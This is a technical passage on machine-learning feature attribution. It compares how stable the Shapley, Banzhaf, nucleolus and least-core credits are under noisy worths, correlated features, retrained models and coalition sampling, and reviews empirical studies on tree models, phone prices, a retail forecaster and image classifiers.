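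With those six groups, copies and near-copies in different groups would still dilute each other's credit. The groups would also be statistically dependent, so the theorem that equates the interventional and conditional games would no longer apply.

The cutoff is also a choice, and a higher one merges more features, until a single group contains them all and receives all the credit. Miroshnikov and colleagues extend their method to a tree of nested groups, in which credit passes from large clusters to smaller ones and finally to single features. This removes the need for a single cutoff, but the credits still depend on the tree, and a different measure of dependence can produce a different tree from the same data.

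## How far each attribution moves when data, model or sample changes

An analyst who computes the same attribution twice often gets different numbers. The coalition worths may contain errors, new data may change the correlations or the fitted model, and a program that samples coalitions may pick different ones each time. No rule is the most stable against all of these changes.

### Random errors in the worths

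Suppose every worth has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas use each coalition's worth exactly once in a feature's credit, with a plus sign if the coalition contains the feature and a minus sign if it doesn't. The variance of the credit is therefore σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

$$\text{Shapley: }\frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}\qquad\text{Banzhaf: }\frac{\sigma^2}{2^{\,n-2}}$$

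The table gives the standard deviation of one feature's credit as a multiple of σ.

| Features | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.745 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.354 | 1.414 |
| 10 | 0.215 | 0.0625 | 1.414 |
| 20 | 0.103 | 0.002 | 1.414 |

With ten features, four of the 1,024 worths cause 86% of the variance of a Shapley value: those of no features, the feature alone, all the other features, and all features together. Each of these four has a weight of 1/10, while the Banzhaf value gives every worth a weight of 1/512.

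In a game about one prediction, the empty coalition is worth zero by definition, and the full coalition's worth comes from the model's actual output, so both have almost no error. If only the other worths contain errors, the Shapley figure for ten features drops to 0.162σ and the Banzhaf figure stays at about 0.062σ.

The nucleolus doesn't average over all coalitions. For the flats, rooms alone and area with district have equal excesses, so the credit of rooms is

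$$x_{\text{rooms}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{rooms})+v(N)-v(\text{area, district})\big]$$

Area has a formula of the same form, and the district gets the rest. If the total is exact and the other six worths have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the nucleolus credits have standard deviations of 0.71σ for area and rooms and 1.00σ for the district. For every feature, the standard deviation is 0.58σ under the Shapley value and 0.61σ under the Banzhaf value. With more features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values average over many more worths, but a nucleolus credit can still depend on a few coalitions.

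Even a small error can exceed the Banzhaf value of a feature that overlaps with others. Suppose k of the ten features are copies of one another, including one or more of them adds a total of 1 to a coalition's worth, and they don't interact with the other features. Each copy then has a Shapley value of 1/k and a Banzhaf value of 2^(1−k). With σ = 0.1, the credits compare with their standard deviations as follows.

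| Copies | Shapley value / standard deviation | Banzhaf value / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 40 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 1.3 |

With eight copies of a feature, each copy's Banzhaf value is barely distinguishable from zero, even though its error is less than a third of the Shapley value's error.

### The safety margin

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, study how errors in measuring a coalition's worth change the ranking of players. Their players are training examples, not features, and a coalition's worth is the accuracy of a model trained only on those examples. Neural network training is partly random, so the same examples can give a different accuracy each time. Wang and Jia valued small photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for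 the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out contributions.

They explain the result with a *safety margin*. Take two players, i and j, and the coalitions that contain neither. Suppose that, for every coalition size, i adds on average at least τ more than j. The safety margin is the smallest error that can reverse the ranking of some such pair in some game, where the size of an error is the square root of the sum of its squares over all coalitions. Wang and Jia give these margins:

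$$\text{leave-one-out: }\tau\qquad\text{Shapley: }\frac{\tau\,(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{k}^{-1}}}\qquad\text{Banzhaf: }\tau\,2^{\,n/2-1}$$

With ten players, the margins are τ, 5.8τ and 16τ. (They all seem to be too large by a factor of √2. For leave-one-out contributions, for example, moving two worths by τ/2 each is enough to produce a tie. The comparison between the rules doesn't change.)

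No semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. An error does the most damage when it is concentrated on the worths with the largest weights, and the Banzhaf value weights all worths equally. For the same reason, the Banzhaf value has the smallest worst-case change in credits for an error of a given size.

Overlapping features often fail the condition on i and j. Of the three pairs in the flats example, only area and rooms meet it. Area on its own is worth 10 points more than rooms on their own, and it adds 12 points more than rooms once the district is known. Rooms on their own are worth 40 points more than the district, but they add 15 points less than the district once the area is known. Area, which is also worth more than the district on its own, adds 3 points less once the rooms are known. The theorem does not apply to the two rankings that involve the district, because what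 the district adds depends so much on the other features.

A stable ranking can still be poor. Wang and Jia tested how well each rule found mislabeled examples in 13 data sets, and the Banzhaf value scored highest on six. On a fraud data set, the Banzhaf value scored 0.47 and the Shapley value scored 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

### When a biased coin is more robust

The safety margin is defined without assuming which worths have the largest errors. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, show that knowing this can change the answer. They also study training data, using weighted Banzhaf values, which include each of the other players with probability w instead of ½.

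In their model of the errors, which they call *Kronecker noise*, each player contributes a pair of random factors, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. The error in a coalition's worth is the product of the factors that apply. Let σ₁₁ be the variance of the "absent" factor, σ₂₂ the variance of the "present" factor and σ₁₂ their covariance. If σ₁₂ is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

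$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_{11}-\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_{11}+\sigma_{22}-2\sigma_{12}}$$

"Most robust" here means having the smallest worst-case uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the whole list of credits. The ordinary Banzhaf value is optimal only if σ₁₁ = σ₂₂, in which case the errors have the same variance in coalitions of every size. If each added player reduces the variance by a third and σ₁₂ is zero, the best w is 0.6, which favours larger coalitions because their worths are more reliable.

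Li and Yu compared rankings across ten random seeds on several data sets. They found that the weight that gave the most consistent rankings varied and was often not ½, and they conclude that no single rule is the most robust everywhere.

### Errors from half-filled inputs

Neither theorem fits feature attribution very well. The trained model is fixed, so its worths don't vary with the randomness of training. The errors come from how the analyst fills in removed features, and correlation affects these errors.

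Some errors in the coalitions' worths cancel. If a program uses the same sample of rows to fill in the features outside each coalition, an unusual row shifts many worths in the same direction. A marginal contribution is the difference between two worths, so any error they share disappears from it.

Errors are also likely to vary with coalition size. They may be largest when about half the features are known, because the program has nothing to fill in when all are known and can use complete rows from the data when none are. Kronecker noise can't represent this pattern, because its variance can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same as coalition size increases.

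Suppose, for example, that there are ten features and the errors in the coalition values are independent. Let the error variance for a coalition of s features be proportional to s(10 − s), with a standard deviation of σ at s = 5. One feature's credit then has a standard deviation of 0.105σ under the Shapley value and 0.059σ under the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value is still more stable, but by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.4 when all coalitions have the same error variance.

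The interventional game adds an error that doesn't average out. It takes the known features' values from one case and the removed features' values from another, and Kumar and colleagues object that the model may behave arbitrarily on such combinations. With ten features, a coalition of one leaves 9 of the 45 feature pairs with values from different cases, and a coalition of five leaves 25. Averaged over the worths that enter a credit, the share of such pairs is 37% for the Shapley value and 50% for the Banzhaf value, so the Banzhaf value relies more on inputs unlike anything in the data.

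Whether this makes its credits worse depends on the kind of error. Suppose the model's output is too high by δ whenever exactly one feature of a pair is known. The first feature's marginal contribution is then too high by δ if the second is unknown, and too low by δ if the second is known. Each case has probability ½ under both Shapley and Banzhaf, so the errors cancel.

Errors that involve more features don't always cancel. Suppose four features are correlated, and the output is too high by δ only when features 1 and 2 are known while 3 and 4 come from another case. This raises the credit of feature 1 by δ/12 under the Shapley value and by δ/8 under the Banzhaf value, so the Shapley value is more stable against this kind of error. It would be unsafe to assume that the Banzhaf value's advantage for training data also holds for correlated features without checking how the errors arise.

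### A change in the correlation

Even without errors, credits change when the data change. In the conditional game for the model x₃(x₁ + x₂)/2, the three rules respond differently to the correlation ρ between x₁ and x₂. These are the changes in credit per unit of ρ, from the formulas derived earlier for ρ above −⅓:

| Rule | x₃ | x₁ and x₂, each |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | +1/6 | −1/12 |
| Banzhaf | +1/4 | 0 |
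| nucleolus | +1/2 | −1/4 |

The nucleolus is three times as sensitive to ρ as the Shapley value. If the true ρ is 0.8, an estimate from 200 rows has a standard error of about 0.042. The nucleolus then gives x₁ a credit of 0.050 with a standard error of 0.011, a fifth of the credit. The Shapley value gives it 0.183 with a standard error of 0.004. The Banzhaf value of x₁ doesn't depend on ρ.

The order reverses if the analyst sets removed features to zero instead. At ρ = 0.8, a small increase in ρ lowers the credit of x₃ by 0.051 per unit under the Shapley value and by 0.077 under the Banzhaf value. The nucleolus doesn't change, because it gives every feature ⅓ whenever ρ is above ½. In general, the nucleolus is piecewise linear and can be steep on one piece and flat on the next, so testing it at a single correlation gives little information about its stability elsewhere. In a pairwise game,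 all three rules give the same credits, so they change equally.

### Models that predict equally well

Retraining can change an attribution even if the predictions hardly change. How much it can change depends mainly on the game.

Let h be the difference between the outputs of two models, and let δ be the root-mean-square size of h on real data. In the conditional game, switching models changes the worth of a coalition S by the conditional expectation of h given the features in S, apart from a constant. Averaging can't increase the mean square, so the root-mean-square change in any coalition's worth is at most δ. The same bound applies to changes in marginal contributions, because each newly known feature adds a part to the conditional expectation that is uncorrelated with the earlier parts, and the mean squares of all the parts can't sum to more than δ². Shapley and Banzhaf values are averages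 of marginal contributions, so their root-mean-square change is also at most δ.

The nucleolus changes continuously with the worths as well. Its bound has a different constant, which depends on the number of features.

The interventional game has no such bound, because it evaluates h on combinations of values that may never occur in the data. According to Miroshnikov and colleagues, conditional attributions are continuous when the distance between models is measured on the data, but interventional attributions can be discontinuous when features are dependent.

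Suppose x₁ and x₂ are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and we add x₁ − x₂ to any linear model of the two. The table gives the resulting root-mean-square changes, which show the size of the problem.

| ρ | Change in the output | Change in the interventional credit of x₁ | Change in the conditional credit of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.07 |
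| 0.999 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |

At ρ = 0.999, the two models are almost indistinguishable on real data, yet the interventional credit of x₁ changes as much between them as it would if the features were independent. Switching between Shapley, Banzhaf and nucleolus doesn't help, because all three give the same credits when there are only two features.

Ordinary fitting produces such pairs of models. In a linear regression on x₁ and x₂, the variance of each estimated coefficient is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²). With 1,000 rows and noise of standard deviation 1 in the target, the standard error is 0.03 for uncorrelated features and 0.22 at ρ = 0.99. Two analysts with separate samples, or one analyst who retrains on new data, could easily get coefficients that differ by 0.3.

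The sum of the two coefficients is much more reliable, with a standard error of only 0.03 even at ρ = 0.99. If the analyst treats x₁ and x₂ as one player, adding x₁ − x₂ to the model changes the group's interventional credit by 0.14, the same as the change in the output. Grouping therefore removes this instability, and the analyst doesn't need to switch to the conditional game.

But analysts don't always want stability. A developer looking for a faulty column needs an attribution that shows when two models use different columns, and the conditional game is stable partly because its attributions don't show this difference.

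### Estimating Banzhaf values from a sample

With 100 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions, too many to evaluate, so programs evaluate only a sample. Two runs can therefore give different attributions even if the game and the model stay fixed.

The simplest method estimates each Banzhaf value separately, by averaging the feature's marginal contributions to random coalitions of the other features. Wang and Jia proposed *maximum sample reuse*, which draws coalitions from all features and estimates feature i's value as the average worth of the coalitions that contain i minus the average worth of those that don't. Each sampled coalition then helps to estimate every feature's value, which reduces the number of coalitions required in their error bound by a factor of n. Li and Yu extended the method to weighted Banzhaf values by including each feature in a coalition independently, with a fixed probability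 that can differ from one half.

Liu and colleagues instead fit the least-squares formula for the Banzhaf value to a sample of coalitions, each paired with its complement. They tested the methods on tree models, for which an algorithm can compute the exact Banzhaf values even with hundreds of features. Each method could evaluate 20 coalitions per feature. The table gives the median squared error over 50 runs, relative to the squared size of the true credits, for four of the eight data sets.

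| Data | Features | Separate sampling | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| BRCA | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

Sample reuse does worst here, despite its better error bound, because it takes the difference between two averages of worths. That difference can be very noisy, since the worths are often much larger than the marginal contributions.

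Kernel Banzhaf succeeds partly because it samples each coalition together with its complement. The fit codes a known feature as +½ and a removed one as −½, so a coalition and its complement have opposite codes, and anything their worths have in common doesn't affect the fitted credits. The average worth cancels, and so does the effect of every interaction between two features, apart from the half that belongs in each feature's credit. In a pairwise game, the estimate is therefore exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine n coefficients. Overlap between pairs of features then causes no sampling error, however strong it is. Only interactions of three or more features can cause sampling error, just as only they can make the rules disagree.

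Liu and colleagues also prove that about n log n coalitions are enough to keep the squared error below a bound that contains a factor γ. γ is the ratio of the part of the worths that the additive formula misses to the part it captures. The median γ in their experiments was around 100, so the bound is much higher than the errors they measured. One reason may be that γ includes the average worth in the part the formula misses. For the flats, γ is 4.1, but it would be 0.22 without the average worth, which the complements remove anyway.

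They then added Gaussian noise to every worth. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate method at low noise, and sample reuse matched it at high noise. These tests compare ways of estimating the Banzhaf value, so they can't show whether it is easier to estimate than the Shapley value. Wang and Jia compared the two values on handwritten digits and found that the Banzhaf ranking settled faster as the sample grew. But they measured how much the ranking changed between successive batches, and a ranking can settle before it is accurate.

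### One missing coalition

Sampling affects the least core differently, because a single coalition can determine the result. Yan and Procaccia draw coalitions at random and solve the usual linear program with only those constraints. To satisfy the least-core constraint for all but a share δ of coalitions, with probability 1 − Δ, they need a sample of order

$$\frac{n+\log(1/\Delta)}{\delta^2}$$

If each constraint may also fail by a small amount, the sample size grows only logarithmically with n, though it also depends on the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest worth of a non-empty coalition. The estimate of ε* from a sample is never too high, because dropping constraints cannot raise the minimum.

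The guarantee covers most coalitions but not the credits. In the six-feature example from Kera and colleagues, the coalition of the four useful features is the only one of the 62 between the empty and the full coalition that shows the bonus of 60. If a sample contains only the other 61, the game looks additive, and the only least-core attribution gives each harmful feature +5. With all 62 coalitions, the nucleolus gives each of them −10.

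The sampled attribution violates only one constraint in 62, so it passes the test with δ = 2%, but it has the wrong sign for both harmful features. The Shapley value is less sensitive to this coalition. Changing the coalition's worth from 100 to the 40 points that an additive game would give raises each harmful feature's credit from 3 to 5.

Kera and colleagues measured the effect in 60 similar games with 10 or 14 players. They ranked the players by credit, then scored how well the top of the ranking matched the useful players and how well the bottom matched the harmful ones. A perfect score is 1.

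| Method | Useful, all coalitions | Harmful, all coalitions | Useful, 10% sample | Harmful, 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| least core, any solution | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| egalitarian least core | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| entropic least core | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Sampling hardly affected how well the least-core methods found useful players, but the egalitarian and entropic versions lost more than a tenth of their score for finding harmful ones. Both still did better than the Shapley value on the same samples. The games were built around rare harm, which suits the least core best, so the size of this advantage may not carry over to trained models.

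Yan and Procaccia also checked whether their worst-case result against estimating the nucleolus from samples matters in practice, using three small data sets on congressional votes, breast cancer and wine chemistry. They trained a logistic regression on every subset of the features, then computed the least core and the nucleolus from sampled coalitions. Sampling a small fraction of the coalitions was enough to find attributions that met nearly all the least-core constraints. For the nucleolus, even with a sizable fraction sampled, the excess was off by more than 0.01 for most coalitions.

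### Adjusting credits one coalition at a time

In *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2024) avoid the linear program. Their simplest algorithm starts with an equal split and a target ε, then checks one coalition at a time. If a coalition's excess is above ε, the algorithm divides the difference equally among the coalition's members and then restores the total.

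For the flats with ε = 22.5, each feature starts with 28.3 points. Area alone has an excess of 31.7, which is 9.2 above ε, so the algorithm raises area to 37.5. It then subtracts 3.1 points from every feature to bring the total back to 85, which leaves 34.4 for area and 25.3 for each of the others. The algorithm continues with the next coalition. If an attribution with no excess above ε exists, the credits converge to such an attribution.

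A more elaborate version finds the smallest possible ε at the same time and uses random batches of coalitions. Gemp and colleagues compared it with the sampled linear program on 2,500 voting games with 100 players, giving both methods the same computing time. They estimated the largest excess from 50,000 random coalitions, and on average their method made it smaller than the linear program did. The linear program sometimes did better when the votes needed were close to half the expected total.

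The method allows only non-negative credits, so it can't identify a harmful feature with a negative credit. Its convergence results concern the excesses, not the credits. Kera and colleagues point out that when the least core contains many attributions, the one this method returns can depend on the starting point, the sampled coalitions and when it stops.

### Which point of the least core?

This ambiguity exists even with every worth known exactly. In the six-feature example, all the least-core attributions below have the same largest excess, 30.

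| Feature | A linear-program solution | Egalitarian least core | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| useful, adds 6 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| useful, adds 8 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| useful, adds 12 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| useful, adds 14 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| harmful | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| harmful | −25 | −10 | −10 |

The two harmful features are interchangeable, but the linear-program solution gives one +5 and the other −25. Another solver, or the same solver with the columns in a different order, could swap these values. If an analyst reports whichever solution the solver returns, the difference between the two attributions is therefore arbitrary.

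The egalitarian least core, the least-core allocation with the smallest sum of squares, is unique and treats equal features equally, but it also makes unequal features look alike, as with the four credits of 17.5. In the 60 games, it correctly ordered only a third of the pairs of harmful players by how much harm they did. The Shapley value ordered all the pairs correctly when it used all coalitions, although it gave more than a third of the harmful players zero or positive credit.

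The egalitarian choice can also be more sensitive to errors than the nucleolus, because it often lies on the edge of the least core. For the flats, it gives 37.5 to area, 27.5 to rooms and 20 to the district. Small independent errors in the six partial worths produce a standard deviation of 1.22σ in the attribution to area and 1.41σ in the attribution to the district, compared with 0.71σ and 1.00σ under the nucleolus.

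The *entropic least core* of Kera and colleagues replaces the largest excess with a smooth approximation and minimises that over all efficient attributions:

$$\eta\,\log\sum_{S}\exp\!\left(\frac{e(S,x)}{\eta}\right)$$

The sum covers all coalitions except the empty and the full one. The temperature η controls how strongly the largest excesses dominate. For any positive η there is exactly one solution, and its largest excess is above ε* by at most η times the logarithm of the number of coalitions. As η approaches zero, the solution approaches the nucleolus.

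At very high temperatures, the formula depends mainly on the variance of the excesses, with equal weight on every coalition. Minimising that variance gives the Banzhaf value shifted by the same amount for every feature, which is the additive repair described earlier. Changing η therefore moves the attribution between an average over all coalitions and a rule based only on the worst ones. For the flats, the credits change from 39.8, 28.8 and 16.3 at high temperatures to 38.5, 27.5 and 19 at temperatures near zero. An analyst with noisy worths could choose a moderate η to keep some of the averaging, but Kera and colleagues use the method only to approximate the nucleolus.

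With 16 features, the entropic method took about 5 seconds, and its credits were within 0.01 of the nucleolus. Their solver for the exact nucleolus averaged 36 minutes in the runs that finished, and half the runs exceeded the one-hour limit. Much of that gap is probably because the solver, when freezing coalitions, solves a separate linear program for each one that is still free. Delbianco and Tohmé, who use the multipliers instead, needed about three seconds with 15 features. Both methods require the worth of every coalition, which for most models takes far longer to compute than the attribution.

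## What tests on trained models have found

Most of the games so far were small enough to work out by hand. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compared the Shapley and Banzhaf values on trained models in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*. Three studies from 2026 added the nucleolus or the least core.

| Study | Models | Shapley | Banzhaf | Nucleolus or least core |
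|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karczmarz and colleagues | trees on tabular data | yes | yes | no |
| Delbianco and Tohmé | linear price model, boosted-tree forecaster | yes | no | nucleolus |
| *Seeing Through Distractions* | image classifiers | yes | in one set of experiments | least core, from sampled coalitions |
| Li and colleagues | boosted trees on 12 data sets | only as one of ten candidates | yes | egalitarian least core |

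The four studies show how far some of the rules disagree on real models. A direct three-way test would apply all three rules to the same worths and repeat this while changing only the correlation between features. None of the four computes both the Banzhaf value and the nucleolus, and none varies the correlation on purpose.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values on trees

Karczmarz and colleagues asked whether the Banzhaf value could replace the Shapley value for tree models. They used data on Boston house prices, a health survey, health insurance and flight delays. On each data set they trained a boosted ensemble of fairly shallow trees and a single tree that could grow 10 to 100 levels deep.

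Their game is the tree-dependent one from the original Tree SHAP. When the calculation reaches a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. If the features are independent, this gives the interventional game.

They counted how many swaps it takes to turn the Shapley ranking of the most important features into the Banzhaf ranking, averaged over predictions.

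| Data | Boosted trees, top 3 | Boosted trees, top 10 | Deep tree, top 3 | Deep tree, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| Health survey | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | 0.23 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

For the boosted models, Shapley and Banzhaf nearly always agree on the top three features. For the deep insurance tree, their rankings of the top ten differ about as much as two random orderings, which are 7.1 swaps apart on average. Much of this disagreement disappears in averages over the whole data set. When Karczmarz and colleagues charted each feature's mean absolute credit, the Shapley and Banzhaf charts were indistinguishable for three of the four boosted models.

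They attribute much of the disagreement on deep trees to rounding errors in the Shapley calculation. On an artificial, very unbalanced tree with a known answer, these errors swamped the Shapley values at a depth of about 50, while the Banzhaf values stayed accurate. Errors also mattered in practice, as two programs for computing Shapley values ordered the top ten features of the health survey model differently, although its trees were only four levels deep.

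The Banzhaf algorithm is faster than the Shapley algorithm because it keeps only one number as it moves through the tree, rather than one for each coalition size. For the deep flight tree, the Banzhaf calculation took 14 minutes, while each Shapley program took more than five hours.

The rounding errors make the deep-tree results hard to interpret, because nobody can tell how much of a 6.79-swap difference comes from the rules rather than the software. They are also a weaker argument against the Shapley value today, because Li and colleagues use a numerically stable algorithm that covers all semivalues, including Shapley.

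Karczmarz and colleagues also prove that the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and any other fixed weighting of coalitions give a feature exactly the same mean absolute credit under three conditions. All features must be true-or-false, every combination must be equally common, and changing that feature from false to true must always move the output in the same direction. The credit then equals half the average change in the output when the feature flips. The theorem does not cover correlated features, because features are independent when every combination is equally common.

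### Stability bands for phone prices

Delbianco and Tohmé report a range for each feature as well as a single number. A feature's *stability band* runs from the lowest to the highest credit it can have in the core, or in the least core if the core is empty. If the band is wide, the feature's credit can vary widely without leaving any group of features with a larger excess than necessary. In a convex game, the band runs from the feature's worth on its own to its leave-one-out contribution.

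The first test uses the linear model of phone prices from earlier, which explains about two thirds of the variation in log price. The fitting method dropped two of the seven features, RAM and screen size. Every pair of the remaining five has a non-negative dividend, so the game is convex. It is also pairwise, so the nucleolus equals the Shapley value and lies at the centre of every band.

The last two columns of the table show more common ways to summarise a model. Mean absolute SHAP averages the absolute value of each feature's Shapley credit over all phones. LIME fits a simple linear model around each prediction, and its attributions are averaged in the same way. Each column is rescaled to sum to 1.

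| Feature | Coefficient | Nucleolus and Shapley | Stability band | Mean absolute SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 0.706 | 0.466 | 0.300–0.633 | 0.425 | 0.382 |
| Storage | 0.516 | 0.300 | 0.160–0.439 | 0.259 | 0.280 |
| Battery | 0.314 | 0.163 | 0.059–0.267 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| Primary camera | −0.274 | 0.067 | 0.045–0.089 | 0.126 | 0.148 |
| Front camera | −0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001–0.007 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

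Rating can be assigned between 30% and 63% of the variance, because much of its contribution is shared with storage and battery. The ranges for both cameras are narrow, and mean absolute SHAP puts each camera above its range. Rating, storage and battery together account for about 0.905 of the variance but get only 0.856 under SHAP, a shortfall (or "excess") of 0.05. Under LIME, the excess is 0.073.

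Delbianco and Tohmé go further and show that the rating has a *justified objection* against the primary camera. The rating, storage and battery as a group are worth enough to give each of them more credit than SHAP does. The objection would fail if a group with the camera but without the rating could match these amounts for storage and battery, where it includes them, and give its other members at least their current credit. No such group exists. Even the other four features together are worth only 0.367 without the rating, while SHAP gives them a total of 0.576.

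### Is it fair to judge SHAP by a variance game?

Mean absolute SHAP measures how far each feature typically moves a prediction, in units of log price. It does not divide the variance, which is in squared units. Suppose two features are independent, don't interact, and move the prediction by typical amounts of 2 and 1. Their shares are 2/3 and 1/3 by mean absolute SHAP but 4/5 and 1/5 by variance. The variance game is additive in this case, so its core contains only the variance split. Mean absolute SHAP therefore fails the test even without correlation or interaction.

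The same check works for the phones. For a linear model, the usual interventional SHAP credits depend on each feature's coefficient and spread, not on its correlation with other features. LIME shares don't depend on correlation either, since they are the sizes of the coefficients divided by their sum. If the phone features had the same coefficients and spreads but no correlation, mean absolute SHAP would stay the same, but the core would shrink to a single point, with 0.531 for the rating and 0.283 for storage. Under mean absolute SHAP, these two together would have an excess of 0.13, more than twice the largest excess in the real data. Correlation therefore makes mean absolute SHAP look better here, because it widens the bands.

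The test gives good reason not to read mean absolute SHAP values as shares of the variance. The Shapley value of the variance game passes the test, so the result isn't evidence against the Shapley value as an allocation rule.

The bootstrap results have a similar limit. Across the 50 refits of the phone model on resampled data, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a feature's share averaged 0.050 for the nucleolus and 0.054 for mean absolute SHAP. On average, 74% of the new nucleolus shares stayed inside the original bands.

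The core was non-empty in only 42% of the samples, because RAM or screen size sometimes had a tiny coefficient of the wrong sign in the model. The resulting ε* never exceeded 0.014, so whether the core is strictly empty matters little here.

Every refitted model was still linear, so the nucleolus and the Shapley value of the variance game were identical in all 50 samples, and the bootstrap can't show which is more stable. Comparing their stability would require refitting a model on which they differ, such as the forecaster of retail orders, but the bootstrap covered only the phones.

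### Price, cost and margin in a retail forecaster

The forecaster has 15 features. Delbianco and Tohmé computed its variance game exactly on 500 later orders, holding removed features at their training average. Interactions of three, four and five features are large, so the pairwise theorem doesn't apply. The core is empty, with ε* = 0.608, so every attribution leaves some group of features short by at least 60.8% of the variance being divided.

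The nucleolus and the Shapley value differ most on unit cost, unit price and margin, which are linearly dependent.

| Feature | Nucleolus | Least-core band | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 0.434 | 0.395 to 0.496 | 0.322 |
| Unit price | 0.169 | 0.135 to 0.183 | 0.093 |
| Margin | −0.197 | −0.296 to −0.104 | −0.011 |
| Sum | 0.406 | | 0.404 |

The Shapley value is outside the band for all three, and for three of the other twelve features. But the two rules give this block of features almost the same total, about 40% of the variance, and differ in how they divide it. If an analyst reported one credit for the whole block, the choice of rule would hardly change the result.

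Delbianco and Tohmé interpret the negative credit as a sign that margin offsets the variation in cost and price. The design of the game may also contribute to the negative credit. Any two of the three features determine the third, but the game varies cost while holding price and margin at their averages, which can't happen in real orders.

The most under-credited group supports the same conclusion. It consists of store, product, discount, unit cost and sales channel, so it contains cost without price or margin. Its worth, calculated from the published credits and excesses, is about 1.36, which means that letting these five features vary while the other ten stay fixed produces 36% more variance than the model's actual forecasts have.

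That can't happen in a conditional variance game, where learning another feature never reduces the worth. For the same reason, neither rule could give margin a negative credit there. The value of −0.197 is correct for the game that Delbianco and Tohmé chose, but its sign depends on that choice.

The Shapley value leaves the most under-credited coalition short by 0.790, and 872 coalitions have an excess above ε*. Changing the rule can reduce that largest shortfall by at most 0.182. The model also predicts later orders slightly worse than a constant guess. The example shows that the two rules can differ substantially on a trained model with dependent features, but it can't show that one of them better describes the causes of order sizes.

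Delbianco and Tohmé also used this game to test shortcuts for larger models. They fitted formulas to a sample of 2,000 coalitions to approximate the worths, then computed the nucleolus of each formula. Formulas with only pairwise interactions explained up to 90% of the variation in the other coalitions' worths, but the worst error in a nucleolus credit was 0.17 to 0.18. Adding more pairs didn't help, but including interactions of three features reduced the worst error to 0.018.

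A second shortcut, which required all interaction dividends to be non-negative, failed badly. This constraint makes the approximate game convex, so its core can't be empty, but the fit dropped every interaction and explained only 32% of the variation. The resulting attribution was stable in the approximate game, but in the real game it gave one group of features about 0.715 less than the group's value.

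### Image regions that help at first and hurt later

*Seeing Through Distractions* examines image regions it calls *contextual distractors*. Adding such a region to the rest of the image lowers the score for the class being explained, even if the region raises the score when little else is visible. For example, flames may raise the stove score when most of the image is hidden, but lower it once the stove is visible.

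The main theorem gives a minimum gap between the credit of such a region under a semivalue and under the least core. The semivalue is the region's average contribution, and the leave-one-out ceiling limits its least-core credit to its effect on the complete image plus ε*. The gap is therefore at least

$$\text{average contribution}-\text{effect on the complete image}-\varepsilon^*$$

Suppose a region adds 2 points on its own, and its average contribution falls steadily to −1 as more of the image becomes visible. Treated as one player, it gets 0.5 under both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value. With ε* = 0.8, the least core gives it at most −0.2, so the gap between the least core and the other two values is at least 0.7. If ε* is above 1.5, the theorem does not guarantee a gap.

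The paper assumes that the region's average contribution never rises as the visible part grows. This assumption ensures that the average is at least as high as the effect on the complete image, but the formula for the gap holds without the assumption. The same bound applies to the nucleolus.

#### The red marker

To test this, the researchers trained two networks, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, to tell dogs, cats and birds apart. They put a red marker on every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and no bird pictures, so that the marker became a sign of a dog. They divided marked cat pictures into 64 patches each and used each network's raw score for "cat" as the worth.

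For each network, they kept 100 pictures in which the marker raised the cat score in weak contexts (visible parts of the picture with a low cat score) and lowered it in strong ones. The table gives the average credit of patches that are at least 40% covered by the marker. Only 74 of the pictures for one network and 80 for the other had such patches, so the averages use only those pictures.

| Network | Least core | Banzhaf | Shapley |
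|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.220 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.355 | 0.419 |

Both averages give the marker more credit than the least core does, although the Banzhaf value comes close to it on ResNet-50.

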